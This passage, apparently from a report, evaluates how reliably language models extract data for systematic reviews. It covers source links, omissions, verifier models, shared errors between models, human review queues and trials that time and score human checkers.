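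Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, studied a task closer to data extraction. Three models assessed the risk of bias in 97 trials from a Cochrane review by answering a fixed set of questions about matters such as randomisation and missing data. A search program then selected passages from each trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the model's answer and explanation. After the researchers reduced the scales to two categories, the models agreed with the human reviewers on 78% to 98% of judgements, depending on the type of bias, but the judge found support for only 60% to 65% of the answers. GPT-5's overall risk-of-bias conclusions matched the human ones every time, but the judge found support for only about 63% of them.

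Liang and colleagues classify nearly all the remaining answers as hallucinations, but their method does not justify this. The judge received at most five passages of 1,400 characters each, or roughly 1,100 words of a much longer article. Support rates rose substantially as the number of passages increased from one to three to five, so some of the missing support was probably elsewhere in the article. Many risk-of-bias judgements also depend on what an article leaves out, such as how investigators concealed the allocation of patients, and no passage can directly support a judgement based on an omission.

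### Values marked "not reported"

Omissions in data extraction pose the same problem. A reviewer can confirm 12 deaths by reading one row of a table, but has to search the abstract, the results, the flow diagram, the table of adverse events and perhaps a supplement to confirm that an article does not report deaths. An entry of "not reported" has no passage to link to, so none of the three tests applies to it.

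Some omissions occur because the model never receives the relevant text. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested software at the UK Health Security Agency that splits each article into chunks and passes only the most relevant ones to the model. They compared 173 extracted values from 24 articles with those of human reviewers. Eight values were missing, seven of them study periods. The prompt for that field specified a duration, with "10 weeks" as an example, but the human reviewers had recorded dates. This mismatch may have contributed to the omissions by directing the search to the wrong passages.

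In other cases, the model overlooks a value in the text it was given. Kosuri and colleagues found 63 entries where EviStreams recorded an event count or group size as "not reported" even though the article stated it plainly and no calculation was needed. They attribute these errors to dense passages and tables that cover several arms.

For each "not reported" entry, EviSearch keeps a list of the pages the model opened. A reviewer can tell from this list if the model never opened the results table, but not if it read the table and missed the number.

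The number of empty cells limits how thoroughly anyone can check them. The figures that Ahuja and colleagues report for their prostate cancer table imply that both extraction agents left about 48% of the cells empty, or 64 of the 133 columns for a typical article. Most of these cells were correctly left empty, since a trial rarely reports everything in such a large table, but they accounted for about a third of all the errors in the table.

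### Which errors models make

Two error analyses show how many wrong values would come with a convincing link. The full breakdown of TrialMind's 76 errors in extracting trial results is as follows:

| Type of error | Number | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate value | 36 | A value, usually with a link to a real passage |
| Extraction failure | 27 | An empty entry |
| Data missing from the input | 10 | An empty entry |
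| Hallucination | 3 | A value without a link |

In nearly half of the errors, the reviewer had no value to check, and in almost as many, the value was inaccurate. Wang and colleagues explain that inaccurate values often arose when an article described similar quantities in several places. For example, an article might first give the number of all patients who received CAR-T therapy, a treatment with modified immune cells, and later give the results for those with lung cancer. A review of lung cancer needs the later figures, but the model may return the total for all patients.

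In this analysis, a hallucination is a value that does not exist in the document. In a separate test of TrialMind, the same paper applies the word to cases where the model confused two outcomes, such as reporting the overall response to a treatment as the complete response. Both numbers may be in the article, so this is a context error in this report's terms, and a search for the reported number would find it. Reported "hallucination rates" can therefore include both errors that a string search would catch and errors that it would miss.

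Kosuri and colleagues examined a larger set of 1,003 discrepancies between EviStreams and the reference standard, drawn from 52 of their 125 studies. The sample included all ten antibiotic trials, but for the other three subjects the team selected studies that covered the lowest-scoring fields. The sample therefore overrepresents errors and can't provide an overall error rate. A language model proposed a cause for each discrepancy, and an expert in systematic reviews checked every proposed cause.

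| Cause of the discrepancy | Share |
|---|---|
| Reference value wrong, blank or falsely "not reported" | 27% |
| Reviewers followed a convention that the article does not state | 24% |
| Two defensible answers | 11% |
| Same answer in a different form | 6% |
| Model omitted a value or a whole row | 14% |
| Model took a value from the wrong context | 16% |
| Unclear | 2% |

Model errors accounted for 298 cases, or 30%. Of these, 138 were omissions. Most of the other 160 were context errors, including 60 that involved the wrong arm, table or time point and 49 that involved the wrong group of patients or a neighbouring column. The classification has no category for invented values. A few of the 160 were copying slips, but in most cases the wrong number was probably printed somewhere in the article, where a link could lead to it.

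Simmons and colleagues tested LLaMa 3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. Of 173 values, only two were hallucinations, but 37 had major errors that misrepresented the source study. Fabrication is a greater risk when a model has to find the studies as well as report them. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes drafts of a lymphoma guideline in which GPT invented 12 studies and gave the wrong data for real studies 15 times. Requiring a link to an article that the user has supplied largely prevents invented studies, but a wrong number from a real study can still meet that requirement.

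### What this means for published accuracy figures

The reference data, the review protocol or the scoring caused 68% of the 1,003 discrepancies, so published accuracy figures may understate how often models extract the right value. Suppose 85 of 100 extracted values match the reference standard in a test. If the 15 mismatches had the same mix of causes, only four or five would be model errors, and about four would be mistakes in the reference.

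This would not make all the other values usable. For three or four of the 15, the reviewers would have followed a convention, such as converting a dose or calculating a standard deviation that the article does not give. The model's literal answer may match the article, but the review team still needs the converted or calculated number. Whether or not this counts as a model error, someone has to correct the entry or add the convention to the definition of the data item.

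The 68% probably doesn't apply to other tests. The team chose most of the studies for their low-scoring fields, where faulty reference values and unclear definitions may be especially common. Members of the team that built the software also classified the discrepancies. In the prostate cancer benchmark for EviSearch, an audit found that only 0.8% of reference values contradicted the page they cited. Such mistakes could explain about a tenth of the 8.3 percentage points of accuracy that EviSearch lost. When Lagisz and colleagues checked their mismatches, they found eight human errors, less than 1% of the reference data.

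Mistakes in the reference can also make a model look better than it is. If the model and the original reviewers both entered the six-month deaths, the test would count the value as correct, and researchers who examined only the discrepancies would never check it. A published accuracy figure is best read as agreement with earlier reviewers. To estimate how many values are wrong, researchers also need to check a random sample of the matching values against the articles.

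### A second model as verifier

A model that rereads the cited passage can test whether the passage answers the question, which string matching cannot do. EviSearch has an attribution verifier that receives a candidate value and the pages cited for it. The verifier is instructed to work out its own answer from the text and image of those pages before comparing it with the candidate. Suppose the candidate is 18 deaths in the drug arm, but the page reports 12 deaths for that arm and the number 18 for something else. A program that only searched the page for 18 would confirm the candidate, while the verifier should find 12 and report a mismatch.

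The paper describes the order of these steps as an instruction, so the candidate could still influence the verifier's answer. EviSearch is stricter with the agent that decides between the two extraction agents, because the software withholds their values until this agent has extracted the data itself.

The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values in the table, but the table was only 91.7% accurate. Part of this gap comes from omissions, which leave the verifier no value to reproduce, but the verifier also reproduced many wrong values. The figures in Ahuja and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many. Suppose a person corrected every error in the cells where the extraction agents disagreed, the cells the verifier did not reproduce and the cells both agents left empty. These make up 63.4% of the table, and correcting them would raise accuracy to 98.04%. The remaining 1.96 points of error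 would lie in the other 36.6% of cells, where both agents found the same value and the verifier reproduced it. About 5% of those cells would therefore be wrong, although some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference.

Agreement between two readings is weak evidence that a value is correct when both have the same sources of error. In EviSearch, the verifier and all the agents run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, and work from the same parsed text and definitions. If a definition is ambiguous, both readings can easily be wrong in the same way. The verifier also works only from the pages it receives. If the value needed is deaths at 12 months and an extraction agent cites a table of six-month deaths that does not state the time point, the verifier may reproduce the six-month number because the 12-month figure is on another page.

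A value can also be correct when the verifier disagrees with it. Ahuja and colleagues tested a version of EviSearch that kept a value only if the verifier reproduced it. This rule removed values from 2.1% of all cells, and 53% of the removed values were correct. In a table with 133 columns, that is about three values removed per article, one or two of them correct. The verifier had often failed to find a number that was on the page. Each rejection replaced a value that had a source link with a "not reported" entry, which is much harder for a reviewer to check.

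The standard version of EviSearch keeps a value that the verifier can't reproduce and flags it for human review. The flags also go to the agent that chooses the final value. In response, this agent corrected 0.38% of cells and introduced errors in 0.34%, so the net effect on accuracy was close to zero. Using the verifier's readings under the stricter rule corrected 0.26% of cells and again introduced errors in 0.34%. The verifier is therefore mainly useful for showing reviewers which values to check.

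A different model might make more independent mistakes, but the result also depends on which model is the judge. In the experiment with cancer abstracts, GPT-5.2 accepted 48% of Gemini's evidence, while Gemini accepted 59% of its own. Gemini was the most lenient judge of each of the three models' answers, including its own. GPT-5.2 rejected about a quarter of its own evidence, so checking by the same model wasn't useless. But no clinicians reviewed the judges' decisions, so we can't tell from these rates how many were correct.

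### Different quotes for the same value

Even when a model returns the same value twice, it may support the value with different quotes. Lagisz and colleagues measured this by running the same prompts on the same PDFs from two Elicit accounts. They used eight test articles from each of the seven reviews and up to ten data items per review, producing 536 pairs of values. The items included species, location and study design, but no numbers for calculating effect sizes, so the results may not apply to outcome data from medical trials.

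The values matched in 476 pairs (89%), but the quotes matched in only 200 (37%). The quotes differed in 248 pairs, and in the other 88 at least one run had no quote. The paper's abstract gives 46% as the share of matching quotes, but according to the detailed results this is the share that differed.

An article may mention its study design in the title, the abstract and the methods, so a different quote may be just as good. Some of the matching values were wrong, since accuracy was about 86% in both runs. In 29 of the pairs that did not match, one run was right and the other wrong. For those pairs, a reviewer with only one run would have received the correct or the incorrect value depending on which account was used.

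Software updates can change the evidence even more. In May 2025 Elicit made its high-accuracy mode the default, and Lagisz and colleagues repeated the extraction the following month. This time 77% of the values matched those from the first run, but only 10% of the quotes did. Accuracy was 82%, slightly lower than before, though the difference could be due to chance.

Some models also quote more consistently than others across repeated runs. Windisch and colleagues compared pairs of quotes by dividing the number of distinct words they shared by the total number of distinct words across the two, so quotes containing the same words score 1. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.90 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.66, although all three usually gave the same answer each time.

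A team that repeats an extraction, for example to update a review, may therefore have to check the evidence again even where the values have not changed. It also needs to keep the quote the reviewer checked, because a later run may not produce it again.

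## Choosing which values people review

A review that extracted EviSearch's 133 columns for 50 trials would produce 6,650 values. Checking them all at one minute each would take a person about 111 hours, most of it spent confirming correct values. A team can save much of this time by reviewing only selected values, called a review queue, as long as the queue contains most of the errors. The team can choose values on which two models disagree, values that fail a machine check, or types of data item where errors are common or serious. It can also check a random sample, mainly to estimate how many errors remain.

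### How much error a partial review leaves

Residual error after a partial review depends on three quantities:

r = e(1 − s·d)

Here e is the error rate before review, s is the share of all errors that are in the review queue, and d is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error in the queue. Suppose a table of 1,000 values contains 100 errors, so e is 10%. The queue contains 60 of them (s = 0.6), and the reviewer corrects 80% of those (d = 0.8). That removes 48 errors and leaves 52, a residual error rate of 5.2%.

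Let e be the error rate before review and s the share of errors that fall in the review queue. Even a perfect reviewer can't bring the error rate below e(1 − s), because nobody checks the values outside the queue. If a team picks values at random, s equals the fraction it reviews, so checking 15% of the table finds about 15% of the errors. A queue is useful to the extent that it catches more errors than a random sample of the same size.

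The formula ignores correct values that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the queue in this example had 150 values, 90 would be correct. A reviewer who wrongly changed 5% of those would add four or five errors, offsetting about a tenth of the corrections.

### EviSearch's review queue

EviSearch queues a cell for human review if its two extraction agents disagree or its verifier can't reproduce the value. Nearly all queued cells come from disagreement, since the verifier can't reproduce only 1.1% of values, or less than one cell per article. Ahuja and colleagues expect disagreement to reveal errors because the two agents read the article in different ways.

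The queue contained 15.6% of all cells and 40% of the table's errors, and 27% of the queued cells were wrong. The effect on accuracy was as follows:

| Procedure | Cells reviewed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EviSearch | None | 91.70% |
| Best single agent | None | 92.27% |
| EviSearch, random review | 15.6% | 93.00% |
| Best single agent, random review | 15.6% | 93.47% |
| EviSearch, review of the queue | 15.6% | 95.22% |

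The fairest comparison is with the best single agent, because a team that doesn't use the queue has no reason to run the other agents. In this comparison, the queue's advantage is 1.75 percentage points. To reach 95.22% with the single agent, a team would have to review about 38% of cells at random, or 51 per article instead of the queue's 21.

Ahuja and colleagues calculated the 95.22% by assuming that a reviewer corrects every queued error, but no one reviewed the queue in this test. They describe the result as a bound on what is attainable in practice.

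For a single article, the queue figures imply about 14 wrong cells out of 133, an error rate of 10.5%. This is higher than the 8.3 points missing from the accuracy score because the scoring gives partial credit for incomplete values. Rounded to whole cells, the formula gives:

| | Perfect reviewer (d = 1) | Reviewer who corrects 80% (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells reviewed | 21 | 21 |
| Errors in the queue | 6 | 6 |
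| Errors corrected | 6 | 5 |
| Queued errors missed | 0 | 1 |
| Errors outside the queue | 8 | 8 |
| Residual error | 6.3% | 7.1% |

A value of d below 1 is realistic. The two people who judged the models' output for Oami and colleagues agreed on whether an outcome entry was wrong in only 76% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. But the reviewer's skill matters less here than which values are in the queue. Even with a perfect reviewer, more than half of the errors would remain, or more than 400 across 50 articles.

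Of the eight errors outside the queue, roughly five are in cells that both agents left empty. In the other three, both agents gave the same wrong value and the verifier reproduced it. Adding all the empty cells to the review would catch those five, but the reviewer would then have to check 63.4% of the table. Checking an empty cell yields about as much improvement as checking a random cell outside the queue, so emptiness alone is a poor guide to errors.

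### When two models disagree

EviSearch's agents run on the same model. In *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews*, Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2024) instead compared two models from different companies, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Both extracted 23 data items from publications of prostate cancer trials. The team refined its prompts on five publications and tested them on another 17, which gave 391 values.

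GPT-4 and Claude agreed on 342 values (87%), and 94% of these were correct. On the 49 values where they disagreed, GPT-4 was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. A team that used Claude's values and reviewed only the disagreements would check one value in eight and see just over half of Claude's errors, but would not see the roughly 20 values that both models got wrong in the same way.

Khan and colleagues then tried to settle the disagreements without a person. They gave each model the other's answer along with the original text or image and asked it to verify the answer, which they call cross-critique. Afterward, the models agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed values, and 76% of these were correct. That is more accurate than either model's original answers on the disputed values, so cross-critique helps if nobody is going to review them.

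If a person reviews only the values on which the models disagree, cross-critique leaves more errors uncorrected. It cuts the review queue from 49 values to 24, but about six of the 25 values that leave the queue are wrong, so even with a perfect reviewer, about 26 errors would remain instead of 20. The 25 newly agreed values had an error rate of 24%, four times that of the values on which the models agreed from the start. A team could keep the cross-critique and still send these 25 values to a person.

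More recent models also leave errors outside the review queue. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in children and adolescents (*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*). They graded 48 data items per study, 384 in all, against values that two medical students extracted and a surgical resident checked.

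| Grades of the two models | Data items |
|---|---|
| Both fully correct | 315 |
| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both incorrect | 15 |
| Different grades | 26 |

Most of the partly correct entries lacked a detail, such as the range that goes with a mean. Vivekanantha and colleagues consider such gaps easy to fill once a person looks at the article. But they count the 28 items that were partly correct in both models as agreements, so a queue of disagreements would not contain them. The queue would have contained half of GPT-5.2's 56 incomplete or wrong entries if the models gave different answers on all 15 items that both got wrong, and 23% if they gave the same answers.

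The paper's main claim is that at least one model was fully correct for 365 items (95.1%), but its own breakdown adds up to only 339 (88.3%). Either figure overstates what a team can use, because someone still has to work out which model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, 98.4% of the legal questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

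The definition of disagreement also affects the size of the queue. Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, had four models extract the brain region targeted in trials of electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The models' answers matched in 48.6% of comparisons when the wording had to be identical, and in 93.9% when synonyms such as "M1" and "primary motor cortex" counted as the same. A queue based on exact wording would consist mostly of false alarms. In one of EviSearch's queued cells, the agents disagreed over "ADT" and "ADT alone", two descriptions of hormone treatment. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by having experts compare the text answers, but the comparison takes some of the time a queue is meant to save.

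### Errors that models share

Two models can agree on a wrong answer. In the prostate cancer test, GPT-4 was wrong on 11% of the 391 values and Claude on 10%. If their errors were independent, they would coincide on about 1.1% of the values, or four, but the models shared about 20 errors.

Nearly all of those 20 seem to have been omissions, since the values the models agreed on had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.92. This is probably because two models that overlook a value both enter "not reported" and therefore agree, while two models that invent a value can enter different numbers. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a value was not invented, but much weaker evidence that a value is absent from the article.

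*From API to Action* describes an error that comparing the models' answers could not have caught. One trial combined non-invasive stimulation with deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery to implant a device. All four models classified the trial as non-invasive, and each cited the sentence that mentioned deep brain stimulation. The source link was valid, but a human expert classified the trial as invasive.

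Choosing models from different companies only partly reduces the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% doesn't apply directly to extraction, which has no fixed list of wrong answers, but articles also contain plausible wrong answers, such as the six-month deaths in the invented heart failure trial.

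As models improve, they may therefore disagree less often but have a larger proportion of their remaining errors in common. The queue would get shorter, which looks like progress, but s would fall.

Adding more models corrects some of the errors that the first models share. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), a study of business records, two models wrongly agreed that 46 items had no match. These errors were among the accepted results, not in the queue of 367 items. Two further models found a correct match for 22 of the 46, but all four missed the other 24. The study had no rule for deciding when to trust an additional model over the first two.

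### Confidence and machine checks

A system can also build a review queue by having one process read the article several times. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 cancer trials. Three models worked together to extract survival and response results, rereading the source to correct them over three rounds. The system then labelled each entry as high, medium or low confidence based on how consistent it was across rounds. An entry counted as correct only if the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval matched the publication exactly.

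The low- and medium-confidence entries made up 63 of 804 (7.8%) and included 43 of the 114 errors. The other 71 errors were labeled high-confidence. Ren and colleagues attribute 50 of these to difficult sources, such as blurred figures or successive reports of a trial with different values, and propose that people also review high-confidence entries from such sources. Correcting every error in both groups would raise accuracy from 86% to 97%. But the paper does not report how many correct entries this rule would send to review, so it is unclear how much work it would add. Three of the authors work for HopeAI, which supplied one of the models.

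The four queues compare as follows:

| Reason for review | Values reviewed | Queued values that were wrong | Share of all errors in the queue (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviSearch agents disagree or verification fails | 15.6% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus disagree | 12.5% | 50% | About 54% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro disagree | 7–11% | 50–68% | 23–50% |
| Low or medium confidence over repeated readings | 7.8% | 68% | 38% |

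*The second row counts errors in Claude's values and the third counts errors in GPT-5.2's. The last row excludes the additional rule for difficult sources.*

The studies define errors differently, so the table can't show which method is best. In each case, though, the error rate in the review queue was several times the rate across all extracted values, and a large share of the errors, usually about half or more, was outside the queue.

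Clinicians may have to review many more cases to reach a low residual error. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured this using the records of 136 patients. With the paper's own selection method, clinicians had to review 46% of the patients before residual error fell to 5%. They had to review 62% when patients were selected by the model's stated confidence, and 82% when patients were selected at random. These figures assume that the clinician's decision is always right.

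Values that fail machine checks are worth adding to any review queue because the checks take almost no effort to run. They can catch errors such as a quote that does not appear in the article or an arm with more deaths than participants.

### Reviewing by type of data item

All of these queues select values by how likely they are to be wrong. A team also has to consider how much harm an error would do. A reviewer can end up checking a disputed drug name while a wrong death count enters the meta-analysis unreviewed because both models agree on it.

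*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* proposes matching the level of review to the type of data item. It tested three models on 58 trials from six meta-analyses and sorted the data into three tiers:

| Type of data item | Proposed human review |
|---|---|
| Study information, such as location and population | A quick look at flagged items |
| Quality assessment, such as risk of bias | A person reviews the model's suggestion and the evidence for it |
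| Statistical results, such as effect sizes | A person verifies every primary effect estimate against the source |

The proposal resembles Cochrane's existing standards, which are stricter for outcome data than for study characteristics. The tests also support strict review of statistical results, because the best model found only about 76% of them, even with prompts written for each medical subject.

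The light review of study information is harder to justify. The models found only 72% to 85% of this information, and missing data made up 88% of all errors in the test. Reviewers who take a quick look at flagged items will not find values that the model left out without a flag. A missing trial location may be tolerable, but a missing population characteristic may be less so if the team plans to use it in a subgroup analysis. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may leave fewer gaps.

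Other documents can require a different division. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model extracting data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis was correct for 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but only 80.0% of text fields and 77.3% of categories. The paper therefore proposes automatic checks for dates and numbers, and mandatory human review for fields that require interpretation. In a trial report, numbers need interpretation too, because the same outcome may appear for several arms, time points and populations. A team should measure accuracy for each type of data item on its own pilot articles before deciding which items to leave unreviewed.

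*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for combining the likelihood of an error with its cost. Let p be the probability that a value is correct, c the cost of reviewing it, L the loss from an error, and h the probability that the value is wrong after review. Accepting the value without review has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and reviewing it costs c + hL. Review is therefore worthwhile when

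p < 1 − h − c/L

Suppose a review takes one minute and leaves a 2% chance of error. If recording the wrong funder does as much harm as losing five minutes of work, the team should check the funder only when the model's entry has less than a 78% chance of being correct (1 − 0.02 − 1/5). If a wrong death count does as much harm as losing 200 minutes, the threshold rises to 97.5%. At the error rates reported so far, the team would check nearly every death count, whether or not the models agree.

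Under this rule, another check by the same reviewer is not worth any time or money if the model's entry is at least as likely to be correct as the reviewer's final version (p ≥ 1 − h). Estimating p is difficult because a model's stated confidence is not a measured probability.

### What a random sample can prove

A random sample of the accepted values can reveal errors that every model shares, because the selection does not depend on the models. Reviewing it corrects few errors, since 100 values are only 1.5% of a table of 6,650. The sample is meant to show whether the rest of the table needs more review.

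Suppose a team checks 100 values and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. At a true rate of 1%, a clean sample would occur 37% of the time. The probability falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the team can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. In a table of 6,650 values, that would still allow about 200 errors. For samples without any errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of values checked:

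| Values checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |

If the team finds two errors in 100 values, the upper limit rises to about 6%.

These limits assume that the checker finds every error in the sample. If the checker finds only 80% of errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3.7% when a sample of 100 values appears error-free. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but extraction errors tend to cluster in difficult trials. One hundred values from four articles are therefore weaker evidence than 100 values spread over the whole review.

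Finding no errors in a random sample of the whole table is also weak evidence that the most important values are correct. If four of the 133 data items are the counts for the main outcome, a random sample of 100 values will include about three of these counts. Finding no errors in three values is compatible with an error rate of over 60%. A separate sample of the counts would help, but 50 trials have only 200 of them, so the team could check them all in less than three and a half hours at a minute each. The team can then draw its random sample from the remaining accepted values, sampling more heavily from entries marked "not reported", where shared errors are especially likely.

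## Accuracy and time when people check extractions

Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers correct and how long the work takes. The most careful test of source links is a randomised trial of the Data Abstraction Assistant, published in 2019, before the language models that now extract data. In that trial, people both extracted the data and placed the links.

### Links placed by people

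The Data Abstraction Assistant displays an article's PDF beside the extraction form. The extractor marks the passage that supports each answer, and the software saves the mark as a permanent link that a second person can follow. Saldanha and colleagues planned a trial to test whether these links would reduce errors and save time compared with ordinary verification.

The trial in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025) had 52 participants, all with some experience of data extraction. Each of the 26 pairs had one member who had authored at least three published reviews and one less experienced member. Every pair extracted data from six articles, two under each of three procedures, in random order. The procedures were ordinary verification, dual independent extraction, and verification with links, in which the less experienced member linked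 every answer before the more experienced one checked the form.

The articles came from four reviews, on preventing falls, lowering cholesterol with antibodies, physical activity after cancer, and omega-3 fatty acids for depression. The forms had a median of 121 data items. Two experienced investigators prepared an answer key, and any difference from the key counted as an error. The results appear in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019):

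| Procedure | Items with an error | Time per article, compared with linked verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with links | 17% | – |
| Ordinary verification | 16% | 20 minutes less |
| Dual independent extraction | 15% | 46 minutes more |

These rates correspond to about 21, 19 and 18 errors on a typical form. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error were 8% higher with links than with ordinary verification, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 17% higher). The odds were 12% higher with links than with dual independent extraction, which is harder to attribute to chance (3% to 22% higher).

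Dual independent extraction therefore took about 66 minutes longer per article than ordinary verification and avoided roughly one error. The 2019 paper concludes that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex data items. It recommends source links for the audit trail they provide, not for accuracy.

The estimate of 20 extra minutes is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1 to 40. An earlier conference abstract by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, gave different figures. It put both kinds of verification at about 90 minutes per study and dual extraction at 142, with error rates of 18%, 17% and 17%. The times may differ partly because participants recorded them themselves for the abstract, whereas the trial protocol gave priority to automatic timestamps, which keep running when someone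 leaves the desk. The 2019 figures are better to use because they come from the full journal paper.

Placing a link for every answer probably took much of the extra time. A language model supplies its own links, so a team that uses one avoids this work. But the trial added both people's time together, so it can't show whether the links made the second person faster.

The accuracy result is more relevant to language models. Experienced reviewers who had a link for every answer left about as many errors as those who had none. In the planners' pilot study, inexperienced extractors got 24% of items wrong, and the planners assumed a verifier would correct half of these errors. If the extractors in the trial also got 24% wrong, the verifiers corrected only a third of the errors, since 16% of items were still wrong after verification.

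### A language model's entries checked by a person

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with a language model. This study within six reviews covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, or about 148 per study. In the human-only arm, which used ordinary verification, 11.0% of items were incorrect. In the other arm, a person wrote the prompts, Claude extracted the data and a second person checked its entries. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024.

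| | Claude, then a human check | One person, then a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The arm with Claude also took a median of 41 minutes less per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently.

The two-point gain in accuracy amounts to about three more correct items per study. Both arms still left many major errors, about 230 with Claude and 250 without, or close to four per study, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Claude with a human check did well if the standard is that AI should be no worse than the human procedure, but both procedures might fail a fixed limit on major errors.

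The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The interval for accuracy with Claude, 90.4% to 91.6%, is what 9,341 independent items would produce, but extraction errors cluster within articles.

Preliminary results from two of the six reviews, which Gartlehner presented in October 2024, show how much the material matters:

| | Children's mental health programmes | Care of bereaved people |
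|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items, with Claude | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| Incorrect items, people only | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Major errors, with Claude | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Major errors, people only | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Median time per study, with Claude | 101 minutes | 89 minutes |
| Median time per study, people only | 173 minutes | 111 minutes |

The error rate differed by eight or nine percentage points between the two reviews, but by only one or two between the procedures. The Claude arm had fewer major errors in one review and more in the other. The time saved per study was 72 minutes in the first review and 22 minutes in the second.

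Adjudicators, who did not know which arm an entry came from, consulted the article to settle discrepancies between the arms, so a wrong value that both arms entered could have passed as correct. The arms agreed on 77.2% of items and differed on 22.8%. Their error rates add up to 20.0%, so on at least 260 items the entries differed although neither was wrong. Gartlehner gives the example of one team extracting the results for everyone randomised and the other extracting the results for those who followed the protocol.

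The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that a language model can improve accuracy and save time. The journal version is more cautious, concluding only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative to human-only methods.

### What the checker contributes

Gartlehner and colleagues compared two complete procedures. The study had no arm in which Claude worked without a human check, and it did not compare checking with and without source links. Its main results cover Claude's entries only after a person had verified them, so the 91.0% reflects the model, the prompts and the checker together.

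The missing number is Claude's error rate before the check. Everything went to the checker, so if the checker introduced no new errors, the share of errors corrected is 1 − 9.0/e, where e is the original error rate in per cent. The final result is compatible with very different checkers:

| Claude's error rate before the check | Share of errors the checker corrected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 12% | 25% |
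| 18% | 50% |

Skipping the check would reduce accuracy only slightly if the first row is right, but it would double the number of errors if the last row is right.

Gartlehner's team had earlier tested an early version of Claude on ten drug trials with 16 data items each, and it was correct for 96.3% of them without any human check. That is higher than the 91.0% with a check in the later study, but it can't supply the missing number because the drug trials were an easier test. The articles were well reported and open access, only three of the 160 items were missing from them, and data scientists helped to run the experiment. When the team repeated the extraction four weeks later, the error rate barely changed (3.7% and 3.1%), but all the errors except one were in different places, so a checker who had corrected the first set of entries would have had to start again with the second.

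A study of patient records offers a clearer comparison. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* describes an AI tool that extracts data from the charts of eye surgery patients, and gives its accuracy both with and without a human reviewer:

| Type of task | AI alone | AI and a person | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as surgical dates | 96.48% | 98.90% | 69% |
| Advanced, such as complications after surgery | 92.62% | 95.60% | 40% |

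People working alone were 82.28% accurate overall, far below the AI, but adding a person to the AI still improved its results. A check by someone less accurate than the model can therefore be worthwhile, presumably because people and models make different mistakes. The checker removed a smaller share of the errors in the harder tasks, which had more errors. Charts differ from trial reports, so these percentages may not apply to trial reports, but a study of them could use the same design.

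One such study is under way. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol from June, describes how researchers will compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human checker with a human-only team on 100 trials in children. The researchers will keep Claude's original entries and test whether the model can find its own errors. But they plan to examine those entries only for items where the two verified datasets differ. When a checker corrects one of Claude's errors, the datasets will usually agree, so the item will drop out of the analysis. To measure the checker's contribution, the researchers would also need to compare Claude's entries before and after the check for all items.

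### Smaller tests of speed

Four smaller tests also timed people who worked with a model's output. In the TrialMind user study, Wang and colleagues gave two participants ten clinical studies each. The participants extracted data from five by hand, and checked and corrected TrialMind's entries for the other five. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* presents LEADS, a model built for medical literature. Two researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks from 90 trial publications, and a randomly assigned half of the tasks came with LEADS's answers.

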